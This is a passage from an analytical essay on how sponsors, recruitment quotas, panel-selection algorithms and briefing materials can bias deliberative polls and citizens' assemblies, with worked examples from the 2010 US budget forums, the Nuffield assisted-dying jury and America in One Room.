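|---|---|
| Cut defence spending by at least 5% | 85% |
| Cut health spending by at least 5% | 61% |
| Apply the Social Security tax to more of high earners' income | 60% |
| Extra 5% tax on incomes above $1 million | 54% |
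| Carbon tax | 54% |
| Raise the age for full Social Security benefits to 69 | 39% |

No cut to Social Security benefits won a majority. Baker was closer to being right about health, where most participants accepted some reduction, although many tables disliked the options and asked for reform of the whole system. Only 47% of the tables reached the $1.2 trillion target.

The first published results had seemed to give the critics a stronger case. On the day of the event, the MacArthur Foundation's release listed a higher retirement age among the reforms that participants preferred. CNNMoney's *Open-mike day at president's fiscal commission* (2010) repeated this on 1 July in its coverage of the commission that the event was meant to inform. But the voting software had sometimes counted a person twice for pressing a button more than once. AmericaSpeaks published corrected figures on 27 July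 and said that the order of the top preferences had hardly changed. By then the press had reported support for the higher retirement age, which 61% of voters had not chosen. Nothing suggests that anyone intended the error, but a sponsor's critics will notice that it overstated support for a pension cut.

The funders may still have had influence. CEPR reported that progressive organizations, including MoveOn and Campaign for America's Future, had worked to get their supporters into the meetings. Among participants, 44% called themselves liberal or somewhat liberal on economic issues and 33% conservative or somewhat conservative. The workbook and the recruitment may have pushed the results in opposite directions, and their effects can't be separated using the final percentages. Choosing participants by lottery would have removed the recruitment effect and made any effect of the workbook easier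 to see.

Esterling and colleagues collected far better data than most events produce. They gathered 2,576 surveys before the discussion and 2,207 after it, and also surveyed national samples and 2,594 people who had registered but did not attend. These comparisons can help show how attending affected people's opinions, but they can't isolate the effect of the workbook, because every table had the same one. Giving half the tables a version with a looser target or a page on health costs would have tested Baker's charge directly. The MacArthur Foundation, which helped fund the event, also paid for this evaluation.

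### Whether outsiders care who organizes

A sponsor with a stake might hire a neutral organizer in the hope that the public will trust the result. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, tested this with 2,992 people in Finland. Each respondent read one of 16 descriptions of a real citizens' jury, in which 33 people had judged the government's climate proposals in 2021. Half the descriptions named the Ministry of the Environment as the organizer, and the other half named university researchers commissioned by the ministry. The descriptions also varied in whether they explained how members were chosen, mentioned the expert hearings or included an extract from the jury's statement. Respondents' answers to six questions formed a trust score from 0 to 10.

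Naming the university made no significant difference, which is a little surprising, since 80% of Finns said in 2024 that they trusted universities. Reading the extract did raise trust. The researchers call this effect very large and say it accounts for over half of the variation in trust, but their own table contradicts this. The total variation in scores is 7,941.6, of which the model leaves 7,839.9 unexplained, so all the descriptions together explain about 1% of it. Average scores in the 16 groups ran only from 5.0 to 5.9. The extract was about making climate-friendly food cheaper, a proposal the jury had liked, and a more critical passage might have had a different effect.

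The experiment provides little evidence about private sponsors, because the ministry commissioned the jury in both versions and respondents never compared it with an energy company or a campaigning billionaire. A government department in a country with high trust in public institutions is also probably unlikely to arouse much suspicion. The budget forums suggest that organized opponents, at least, care a great deal about who pays. These opponents have the time to look up funders and a reason to publicize them, and most newspaper readers may learn about a sponsor's interest only from the opponents.

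### The market for public engagement

Organizers depend on sponsors for work, and the Texas polls show some of the ways this can affect a poll's design. Luskin and colleagues say that the utilities paid "a substantial sum" and had questions added for market research, such as whether customers would sign up for meters that charged different rates at different times of day. Participants differed from people who stayed at home on 81% of the questions about joining company programmes, compared with 6% of the policy questions, so the sample was much less useful for marketing than for policy. After the first poll, organizers also made the meeting shorter than a full weekend, partly to save money.

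Lehr and colleagues concede that fewer polls might have produced the same basic results, but each company wanted its own. The organizers also gained from the polls. Deliberative Polling is a registered trademark, and the fees funded research at the university centre that Fishkin directed. Thomas, the former regulator who had proposed the method to Central and South West, later helped write the favourable assessment of it. These interests were not secret, and people who design a method often know most about it, but much of the evidence that the polls worked comes from people with a professional interest in their success.

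The incentives don't all favour the sponsor. A utility that pays for a deliberative poll wants credibility, which an organizer with a reputation for bias can't provide. Fishkin agreed to work for the company on the understanding that all the interested groups could help to prepare the materials. The need for credibility gives an organizer a commercial reason to be fair wherever opponents can see what it is doing. It gives much less protection against choices they never see, such as an option that the sponsor dropped before the advisory committee first met.

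Nobody has yet measured whether organizers who depend on commissions produce results that suit their clients. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, suggest a way to test for this. They mention Baker's suspicion of the budget forums and, from the opposite side, the judge Richard Posner's complaint that deliberation is a "power grab by the articulate class". They reason that if organizers have hidden agendas that work, the same lean should appear across many events. They did find a lean across 65 poll questions, but they classified the changes by the values involved, not by who had paid, and could use only questions on which opinion had changed significantly. Sorting a complete set of polls by sponsor would show whether results lean toward the client, provided that the organizers released the questions on which nothing changed.

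## Quotas and algorithms that decide who takes part

AmericaSpeaks let anyone register for its budget forums, so campaign groups could send their supporters. Inviting people by lottery mostly prevents this, but most of those invited decline, and those who accept tend to differ from those who don't. Organizers try to correct the difference by setting quotas and using software to pick a panel that meets them. The quotas and software they choose affect which opinions panel members hold before they hear from any expert.

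### Who accepts an invitation

Spada and Peixoto's *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 mini-publics in an OECD database, with nine in ten below 11%. These figures are rough because organizers count differently. Britain's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people in 2017, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to join the pool of volunteers. Its acceptance rate was therefore 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

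Some people agree to attend and then don't come. In the Dutch Civic Forum, 8% of the people invited agreed to attend, and only 52% of those selected came (Germann 2025, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*).

Low acceptance can make an assembly less representative because people don't seem to refuse at random. Spada and Peixoto cite research by Jacquet (2017) in which people declined because they were busy, preferred to concentrate on private life, disliked public meetings, doubted their own ability, felt alienated from politics or thought the event would change nothing. Someone who distrusts politicians may well have different views on a new tax, and a quota for age or sex won't make up for her absence.

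Organizers can influence who volunteers by choosing the list they invite people from. Electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. A company that recruited from an online panel for a forum on its own AI models would miss people who are rarely online. Germany's population registers are local, so organizers must choose cities before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for choosing cities in proportion to population.

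Payment can also affect who takes part. In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with Spada and Peixoto, the Australian practitioner Kyle Redman describes a proposal to pay members 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. That would probably help people who can't give up the time unpaid, though Spada and Peixoto warn that nobody knows whether large payments introduce other biases.

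### Forty seats for 400 volunteers

Suppose an organizer uses quotas to fill a 40-seat panel. The organizer sends 10,000 letters and gets 400 volunteers, a typical response rate of 4%. People without a degree make up a fifth of the population, so the organizer reserves 8 seats for them, but only 16 of the volunteers have no degree.

chance of a seat without a degree = 8 / 16 = 50%

chance of a seat with a degree = 32 / 384 ≈ 8.3%

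This makes up for a difference at the previous stage, though it looks unfair to graduates. If the letters went out in proportion to population, 2,000 went to people without degrees and 8,000 to graduates. The quota then gave letter recipients in both groups the same 0.4% chance of joining the panel (8 / 2,000 and 32 / 8,000).

Quotas and algorithms can't make the 16 volunteers without degrees typical of everyone without a degree. Of the people without degrees who got a letter, 0.8% volunteered, compared with 4.8% of graduates, and those who did may be unusually interested in politics. Eight of the 16 will hold a fifth of the seats.

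The organizer also decides which characteristics get a quota and how tight it is, for example whether a panel of 40 must have exactly 20 women or can have 19 to 21. Spada and Peixoto report that recruitment firms often advise two or three "hard" targets, which apply to every combination of characteristics, and a larger number of "soft" ones, which apply only to the total for each characteristic. Five age groups, five levels of education and two sexes make 50 combinations, and adding five income bands and five regions makes 1,250. A panel of 40 can therefore match the population on each characteristic and still have no young women on low incomes.

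Quotas also miss opinions unrelated to the chosen characteristics. Suppose that half the public favours a policy but 70% of the volunteers do, and that support is equally common among the old and young, graduates and non-graduates. Then the expected number of supporters on the panel is:

40 × 0.70 = 28, instead of 40 × 0.50 = 20

Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, since fewer than one in a hundred panels of 40 people drawn at random from the public would have 28 or more supporters. A larger panel would reduce the effect of chance but not the lean, because 400 members from a bigger pool of the same kind would include about 280 supporters. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about selection by lottery, makes a similar complaint that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for unrepresentative volunteers.

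### How software picks the panel

With a single quota, the choice of software hardly matters, since any even-handed method would give each of the 16 volunteers without degrees a 50% chance. In practice, organizers set quotas on four to eight characteristics at once, which makes it hard to find even one panel that meets them all. People in the same group can then have very different chances of being selected.

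*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared two methods. The older one, called LEGACY in the paper, was the standard software of the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that recruits panels. It fills seats one at a time, each time setting aside volunteers who seem likely to cause a quota violation later and picking at random from the rest. This method is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice for the next seat without considering all possible panels. It usually finds a panel that meets the quotas, but it doesn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

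The people who are disadvantaged belong to several over-represented groups at once, such as a graduate from a district and an age group that both volunteered in large numbers. Flanigan and colleagues considered whether such people might compensate by volunteering more often. In the median panel, the least likely volunteer had at most one hundredth of the average chance of selection. People like this would have to volunteer 100 times as often as the average citizen to compensate, which is impossible when 2 to 5% of people accept.

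Their replacement, LEXIMIN, chooses a lottery over whole panels:

1. The program starts with a small set of panels that meet every quota.
2. It calculates how likely each of these panels should be so that the volunteer with the lowest chance does as well as possible.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would raise that lowest chance further, adds it and recalculates.
4. When no new panel would help, it raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, then the third, and so on.
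5. It draws one panel at random using the resulting probabilities.

For example, if a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and the volunteers are Anna, Ben and Carl, the only valid panels are Anna with Ben and Anna with Carl. Anna is certain of a seat. If the program gave the first panel a 90% chance, Carl would have only a 10% chance, so it gives each panel 50% to make Ben's and Carl's chances equal.

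Flanigan and colleagues ran both methods on the volunteers from ten real panels, five of which are in the table. The figures for the older method are upper limits, so the true chances may be lower.

| Recruiting organization | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, older method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
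| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

LEXIMIN maximizes the lowest chance of selection, so it was bound to do well on that measure. But it also reduced the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine of the ten panels. In the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the older method than any volunteer had under LEXIMIN.

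These gains make selection fairer to volunteers, but it is unclear whether they change what a panel recommends. Flanigan and colleagues checked groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as young women, in only one panel, where the two methods represented them about equally well.

### Public lotteries, false answers and dropouts

Few people can check a program that solves a problem of this size. For a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organizer turn LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits live. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance was 4.7%. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) worked out how much fairness an organizer must give up to use such a list, and found that such lists work well on real data. A public draw makes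 the last step hard to rig, but it doesn't check the invitation list or the quotas, which the organizer settled weeks earlier.

Volunteers report their characteristics themselves, and quotas give them a reason to lie. In the example above, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would raise his chance from 8.3% to 47%, and might take a seat meant for someone without one. LEXIMIN makes this worse, because as a pool grows, people who misreport the right combination of characteristics can push their chance close to 100%. One remedy is to keep the highest chance as low as possible, but Baharav and Flanigan (2024) point out in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that this often leaves many volunteers with no chance. Their method, Goldilocks, is designed to avoid both extremes.

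*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) introduces the most recent alternative, MAXENTROPY, which makes every valid panel equally likely. An organizer could get the same result by drawing 40 names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passed, but this would take far too long without the paper's shortcuts. Under certain assumptions, MAXENTROPY also limits what volunteers can gain by lying as well as any method can. It was less fair to individuals than LEXIMIN. Across 47 real panels, the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% for LEXIMIN and 2.1% for the older method. In tests on 86 sets of volunteers, MAXENTROPY failed to produce a panel within the time limit for 8 of them.

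They also tested how the methods treat characteristics that have no quota. They removed one quota at a time, such as the one on age, ran each method, and checked how often the panel would have met the missing quota anyway. MAXENTROPY did better than LEXIMIN. In many cases LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting the missing quota, because its lottery covers only a small set of panels. Most of the problem disappeared when they kept each volunteer's chance of selection the same as under LEXIMIN but spread those chances over as many panels as possible. The software can therefore affect groups that the organizer never thought about. But no method that chooses only from the volunteers can correct a lean it has no information about. If 70% of the volunteers favour a policy, no quota relates to it, and the draw treats all valid panels equally, a panel of 40 will still have about 28 supporters on average.

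Some of the chosen members then drop out. Organizers usually pick a few extra people, and de Azevedo and Gölz cite a 2025 paper by Assos and colleagues on how best to choose these alternates. Dropouts can matter a good deal in a small panel. In 2023 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British policy research body, commissioned England's first citizens' jury on assisted dying, in which health professionals give or prescribe lethal drugs to a patient who asks for them. The jury met from April to June 2024. The recruitment data in the council's *Citizens' Jury* show that 34 people were chosen, 30 took part and 28 were present at the end. The missing included both members whose disabilities limited them a lot, and disability rights groups are prominent in the campaign against changing the law.

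### The dispute over the Nuffield jury

The jury is also a good test of opinion quotas, because the organizers used them and opponents attacked the result. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' interim report, *Citizens' Jury* (2024), the Sortition Foundation wrote to 7,000 addresses and asked volunteers about their views as well as characteristics such as age and education. The Council based its targets for the mix of opinions on its February 2024 survey of 2,000 people in England. It called them targets rather than strict quotas because the jury was so small, but it set minimums to protect minority views.

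The table combines the recruitment data with the final vote on whether the law should change.

| View on legalizing assisted dying | Public, in the survey | 34 people chosen | 28 who stayed, at the start | The same 28, final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 69% | 22 (65%) | 17 (61%) | 20 (71%) |
| Against | 15% | 6 (18%) | 5 (18%) | 7 (25%) |
| Neutral or unsure | 16% | 6 (18%) | 6 (21%) | 1 (4%) |

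When the Council published the vote, Care Not Killing (2024), an alliance that opposes assisted dying, pointed out that 65% of the panel had favoured a change before hearing any evidence. Its chief executive, Gordon Macdonald, said that a court jury "must be rigorously impartial with no strong views" about the case.

The figure is correct, but the panel was slightly less favourable to assisted dying than the public was. The objection is really to the aim of matching the public. Macdonald's own standard would have changed little, because excluding everyone in the survey with a strong opinion on either side would leave a group that was 59% in favour. Only a panel with equal numbers on each side would have removed the majority, and its vote could not have represented the public's.

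A better argument for equal numbers is that they might improve the discussion. With 6 opponents among 34 people, a small group of six would have about one opponent, who would have to make the case alone unless the speakers or the facilitator helped. An organizer who wants the strongest arguments from both sides could reasonably choose a balanced panel and give up any claim that it mirrors the country.

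The final vote was close to the survey, with 71% in favour compared with 69%. At least five of the six members who began neutral or unsure had taken a side by the end, and both camps grew. This counts against the possible criticism that the jury confirmed what its members already thought. The totals don't show how many people switched sides.

Care Not Killing also criticized the sponsor, saying that the Council's director had previously run the charitable arm of a group that campaigns for assisted dying, and that the project's funder had supported another campaign on the same side. Right To Life UK, another opponent, said that the Council had to remove an advisory board member who had publicly supported assisted dying. The Council said in its interim report that the funder, the AB Charitable Trust, had no influence over how the jury was run, and in Civil Service World's *We ran England's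 first citizens' jury on assisted dying* it described itself as a "broker" with no position of its own. These connections explain why opponents were unwilling to trust opinion targets that the Council had taken from its own survey, but they don't show that the recruitment was biased.

The targets have been useful to the sponsor. *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' briefing for members of parliament, still describes the jurors as "selected to reflect the demographics and existing views of England".

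### Whether opinions should have quotas

The argument for opinion quotas is that they directly correct the lean in opinion that other quotas miss. In the invented example, reserving 20 seats for supporters of the policy and 20 for opponents would remove the extra eight supporters.

How representative an assembly is may also matter to people outside it. Germann asked 1,308 people in Ireland to read about an invented decision on a universal basic income, always with an outcome they opposed. They considered the process considerably fairer when they read that a representative mini-public had advised parliament. A skew of 5 percentage points in the mini-public's education or initial opinion cut this gain roughly in half, and a skew of 20 points could eliminate it. However, respondents were told the exact size of the skew, which most citizens never learn unless a campaign group publicizes it. In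 the opinion version, the over-represented side was also always the one they disagreed with.

One objection to quotas on opinion is that nobody can check what a volunteer really thinks. Organizers can ask for proof of age or address, but they have to rely on what he writes on the form about his view on a tax. If 280 supporters and 120 opponents compete for 20 seats each, a supporter's chance is 7% and an opponent's is 17%. A supporter who pretends to be an opponent therefore more than doubles his chance of a seat, and he brings back the lean that the quota was meant to remove. A well-organized campaign could tell its members to do this, although enough of them would first have to be in the random sample of people who receive letters.

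The wording of the question is another problem, because it determines which opinions the panel balances. The Nuffield survey asked whether assisted dying should be legal. Care Not Killing cited a poll in which 56% of people who supported it in principle doubted that it could be implemented safely. A target based on that question might have produced a noticeably more sceptical jury. Informed people could have defended either question, so whoever chooses between them influences who takes part.

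I think opinion quotas are still worth using on subjects where people already hold firm views, as long as someone other than the sponsor picks the question. On a new subject, most people have no settled view, so a quota would balance guesses. Organizers who reject opinion quotas could at least ask the question at sign-up and publish the answers beside those from a national survey. Readers would then know whether the panel started with 20 supporters or 28.

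### What a panel can claim to represent

Spada and Peixoto doubt that better quotas can justify the usual claim that a mini-public represents the population. The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members. If 60% of the public supports a policy, random samples of that size will mostly show between 45% and 75% support, even if everyone accepts the invitation. Members also influence one another once they start talking, so a second panel from the same population might reach a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto prefer to defend mini-publics on narrower grounds, such as including people whom existing institutions leave out or preventing organized minorities from dominating.

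Redman had answered an earlier version of their argument. He requires at least 80% support for a recommendation, so that a moderate error in who attends is unlikely to reverse the result. In the example, the 28 supporters would win a simple majority but fall four votes short of 80%. Spada and Peixoto replied that seeking consensus can produce shallow agreement and favour the status quo. A high threshold also does not protect against a panel that leans the other way, which could block a proposal that most of the public would support after the same discussion. By the end, Redman was content to call his panels "broadly representative – just not statistically representative".

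Spada and Peixoto propose recruiting one large sample, splitting it at random into several assemblies that work separately on the same question, and combining the results. This would show how much the outcome depends on who happens to be in each assembly. It would be expensive, and it suits processes with a fixed list of options better than those where each group writes its own proposals. They know of nobody who has tried it.

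## Briefing materials and the panels that check their balance

Even if an organizer split one large sample into several assemblies, they would all still read the same booklet. Deliberative polls have a well-developed procedure for keeping the booklet fair, in which an advisory group checks it before participants see it.

### How an accurate booklet can lean

The people who write a booklet have to compare each proposal with something. Suppose that a city spends €100 million a year on buses and already plans to spend €125 million next year. A proposal to spend €120 million is then either a rise or a cut:

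compared with this year: 120 − 100 = €20 million more

compared with the plan: 120 − 125 = €5 million less

Both figures are correct, but a group that sees only the first will probably discuss whether the city can afford it, and a group that sees only the second will probably discuss what to cut. Choosing between a total and a percentage raises a similar problem. The National Issues Forums Institute (2024), an American non-profit, publishes guides for public discussion. An earlier immigration guide from the institute gives the number of undocumented immigrants in the United States as about 10.5 million. That sounds larger than 3% of the population, though the two are roughly equal.

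Titles and order matter too. The first approach in the 2024 guide is called "Welcome Newcomers" and begins with the sentence "Immigration has made America strong." Other approaches can have equally warm introductions, but readers see this one first. An organizer could test whether order makes a difference by printing half the booklets with the approaches reversed, at almost no cost. Gastil and colleagues note that organizers of deliberative polls loosely modelled their briefing materials on the institute's.

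The number of arguments on each side is easier to check. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's theory that groups move toward the side for which they hear more arguments. Giving each side the same number of arguments helps, but three arguments against a tax may be the same argument worded three ways.

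Writers also decide what to describe as a cost. More visas for low-skilled workers could be a cost to the workers who compete with them or a benefit to farms that can't fill jobs. America in One Room, a national deliberative poll held in 2019, asked participants about issuing more of these visas "for industries that need them, like agriculture and service". This wording puts an argument for the proposal into the question. Support among Republicans rose from 31% to 66%. The wording was the same before and after the discussion, so it can't explain the rise by itself, but it shows that a slanted phrase can pass review.

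### The review for America in One Room

Three organizations ran the event in Dallas: the Center for Deliberative Democracy at Stanford University, which Fishkin directs; Helena, a non-partisan organization; and By the People Productions. The paper by Fishkin and colleagues and the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room*, a summary of the results, describe how they prepared the materials:

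1. The organizers chose five topics, mostly from a survey of what the public wanted presidential candidates to discuss. The topics were immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.
2. They collected 47 specific proposals that candidates or other policymakers were already debating.
3. Policy experts from both parties prepared a booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, and the organizers turned it into short videos as well.
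4. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the booklet for balance and accuracy.
5. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants before they saw any of the material. It also surveyed a control group of 844 people who never received it.
6. In Dallas, 526 voters discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, and moderators tried to cover the booklet's arguments on both sides.

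Checking the text before the first survey is a useful precaution, because nobody can then adjust the arguments after seeing which proposals are popular. Using existing proposals also stopped the organizers from inventing options that suited them. But it let current politics influence which proposals were included, at a time when the Democrats were choosing a nominee from a crowded field and a Republican president was seeking re-election. Fishkin and colleagues list six environmental proposals on which the parties were sharply divided, five calling for more action on climate change and one for more oil and gas production.

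In comments on a workshop, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Fishkin describes the committee's role more generally. Its members are stakeholders (people and groups with an interest in the issue), who supervise both the briefing materials and the questionnaire. In the Texas utility polls, the organizers rewrote the text until every committee member accepted it, which gave each member a veto. The summary of America in One Room includes no rule for settling disagreements.

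When two panel members dispute a claim, the organizer can delete it, attribute it to one side or print a reply beside it. If members can veto text, deleting the claim is the quickest way to get agreement, so the booklet may leave out the facts the two sides most need to argue about. If the organizer has the final say, disputed facts can stay, but members have to trust the organizer's judgement.

After the event, the Center for Deliberative Democracy published participants' evaluations and knowledge scores, opinion changes by party, a list of the expert panellists and a report on the survey method. These materials include no drafts of the booklet or comments from the committee. An outsider can judge the final text, but can't see what the committee objected to or how often the organizers agreed.

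### What reviewers miss

Reviewers from opposing sides are good at finding arguments that one side alone would miss, but they are much less likely to question something they all believe. In Dallas, support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that President Trump had left, rose from 47% to 74% overall and from 23% to 62% among Republicans. The summary attributes this to participants learning more about the agreement. That may be right, but Republican policy experts may also have liked trade agreements more than Republican voters did. If so, a review by experts from both parties could have approved a booklet that gave those voters' objections too little weight. Fishkin writes in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that experts and stakeholders bring diversity but "are not the public".

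Whoever picks the committee also decides whose objections count. Fishkin called the workshop "imbalanced" because its organizers had invited critics of deliberative democracy but no critics of the approach they were comparing it with. Dean Baker, who complained about the 2010 budget forums, was not on their advisory committee, although some of its members shared his suspicions. One partial remedy is to let anybody contribute, which helps groups that know about an assembly and have time to write. According to the RSA, a British charity that promotes public participation, the public can submit evidence to an assembly, and an independent advisory group can then draw on it.

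The organizer usually makes the final decisions on briefing materials, since it drafts them and decides what to do with comments. It can also have close ties to the committee that reviews them. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* lists as a senior adviser Gombojavyn Zandanshatar, a former foreign minister of Mongolia who co-chaired the advisory committee for deliberative polling there. He may have become an adviser only later, and a former minister has standing of his own, but a committee is a weaker check if its leaders work with the organizer. The OECD recommends that evaluators look for an established process for inviting and responding to stakeholders' comments. If organizers published their responses, outsiders could see when they had overruled a reviewer.

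Reviewers can also miss plain mistakes. Fishkin and colleagues list a proposal to commit to the "2014 Paris Agreement", which governments adopted in December 2015. If participants saw the wrong date, experts from both parties had missed it. The error probably changed nobody's mind, but it suggests that people checking for bias can miss mistakes that favour neither side.

Organizers often cite participants' approval as evidence that the process worked. In Dallas, 90% of participants rated the briefing materials valuable, but a booklet can be both valuable and one-sided. Asking participants whether it was balanced would be better and would reveal an obvious lean, especially if the organizer reported the answers separately for supporters and opponents of each proposal. It would not reveal a missing option or argument that participants had never heard of. The knowledge test has the same weakness.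 Participants' scores rose from 46% to 60% on seven questions, which shows that they learned the material. But the organizers based the questions on the topics discussed, so the scores don't show whether the material was complete.

### A test for a lean across many polls

The main test for a bias that reviewers share is a study by Gastil and colleagues, who found a shift toward cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist answers across 65 poll statements. They trained coders for two weeks, without telling them the hypotheses, to rate how far each statement expressed certain values. A cosmopolitan statement, for example, takes a global view and favours cooperation with other countries, while a collectivist one puts the community before the individual.

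They then compared the ratings with the change in support for each statement, counting a rise from 36% to 51% as +15. In the table, a positive correlation means that statements expressing the value tended to gain support. Coder agreement runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1.

| Value | Correlation with opinion change | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | 0.02 | 0.88 |
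| Cosmopolitan | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Egalitarian | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Collectivist | 0.11 | 0.58 |

These are weak relationships. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for, and 0.21² is about 4%. The researchers also used a lenient standard, marking any result that had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. With five independent tests and no real relationship anywhere, the probability of at least one such result is:

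1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Gastil and colleagues report a probability of 0.09 for the collectivist result, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives about 0.19 on the same one-sided test. Either the correlation or the reported probability is probably a misprint. If the correlation is correct, the result does not meet even the lenient standard.

Gastil and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data. The Stanford center had published only the questions on which opinion changed significantly, so those with little change are missing, which usually makes a correlation look stronger. Many of the 65 statements also came from the same events, with the same participants and booklet, so they provide less evidence than 65 separate polls would. But with such a small sample, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.25 to 0.30 or more, so it can't rule out a modest shift to the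 left.

The pattern was clearest in the 25 statements about facts, such as the claim that free trade creates jobs, where the correlation with opinion change was 0.43 for cosmopolitan statements and 0.53 for collectivist ones. If the briefing influenced participants, it would probably have most effect on these beliefs, because it is one of their main sources of facts. However, a briefing that corrected a common mistake would produce the same pattern as one that repeated a mistake the experts shared. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the beliefs participants adopted were true. They could do this for the number of immigrants in a country, but it would be much harder for the effect of trade on jobs.

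Other explanations don't involve the booklet. Gastil and colleagues suggest that asking people to look for the common good may make them think more about collective values. Meeting strangers could also matter. In polls in Bulgaria and Australia, participants became more favourable toward policies that helped the Roma and Aboriginal people, which Fishkin and colleagues connect with research showing that contact reduces prejudice. They also argue that partisans arrive having heard mostly one side, so balanced arguments should move them toward the other.

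America in One Room allows a rough comparison with the earlier pattern. The control group's opinions barely changed, while the participants' changed like this:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 37% | 22% |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying | 45% | 25% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 47% | 74% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54% | 39% |
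| Give every newborn child a savings bond | 43% | 13% |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | 48% | 40% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35% | 25% |

The changes on refugees, immigration and trade fit the cosmopolitan pattern, but the falls in support for a higher minimum wage, bonds for children and universal Medicare go against the egalitarian and collectivist patterns. The comparison is only suggestive, because no blind coders rated these proposals and this was one event in one country. It makes a general bias toward the left less likely, but a shared preference for openness to other countries remains possible, whether it came from the experts, the contact between participants or the facts.

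### Reading compared with discussing

Experiments that separate reading from discussion could show how much effect the booklet has by itself. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* states that researchers must continually examine whether deliberative polls provide good conditions for deliberation, and cites two experiments that tested parts of the method separately, one in Tanzania and one in New Haven, Connecticut.

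In the New Haven experiment, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, studied discussions of two local issues. One was the expansion of an airport, which residents already argued about, and the other was revenue sharing between towns, which few had considered. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. After the first session, everybody had been exposed to the invitation, the booklet and casual conversation with other participants, but only half had formally discussed each issue:

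effect of discussion = opinion of those who have read and discussed − opinion of those who have only read

Discussion accounted for most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials. The effect on opinions about the airport was smaller, probably because people had heard the arguments before. Only 133 people took part, so each half had fewer than 70 and the estimates are rough. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment and the Tanzanian one for their claim that information alone changes people's opinions little or not at all.

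Other studies have found that preparation matters more. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) describes Goodin and Niemeyer's study of a citizens' jury, in which opinions changed most before the deliberation. The study had no control group. The paper also cites research on deliberative town halls that attributed most of the gain in knowledge to the preparatory period.

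Their own experiment tried to separate the effect of reading from the effects of thinking and talking. In 2017 they recruited constituents of two US senators and randomly assigned them to three conditions, all with the same information about immigration policy. Of the 402 people in the analysis, 198 joined moderated online text discussions in groups of two to nine. Another 102 worked through the same stages alone, in a survey that made it hard to rush. The remaining 102 could read the material and watch the videos or skip them. The table shows gains over this last group, in percentage points.

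| Outcome | Guided reflection alone | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average across 41 questions | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | 5 | 9 |
| Correct answers about immigration | 7 | 4 |

The difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance, but discussion clearly didn't teach people more facts than careful reading did. Discussion did make them more satisfied and more likely to feel that they had changed their minds. The experiment didn't measure whether reading or discussion made participants more or less favourable to any policy. People in the discussion groups had to turn up at a set time, and 32 of them never finished the survey. The researchers used statistical weights to correct for differences between the groups. The results still suggest that sending people a booklet achieves less than getting them to work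 through it, which is a warning for organizers who post reading to members before the first meeting.

None of this shows that a booklet's content has little influence. In the 2017 experiment, people who reflected alone and people who joined a discussion considered the same three approaches to immigration and the same drawbacks of each. Nobody received different approaches, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the choice of those three mattered. In a deliberative poll, the moderator also takes much of the agenda from the booklet. A missing argument may have little effect on a person who reads alone, but it may have a larger effect on a group that spends 90 minutes discussing the arguments in the booklet.

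To measure this, researchers would have to vary the booklet and the discussion separately. Suppose that two booklets have both passed an advisory committee, that everybody starts with 49% support for a proposal, and that support ends up as follows:

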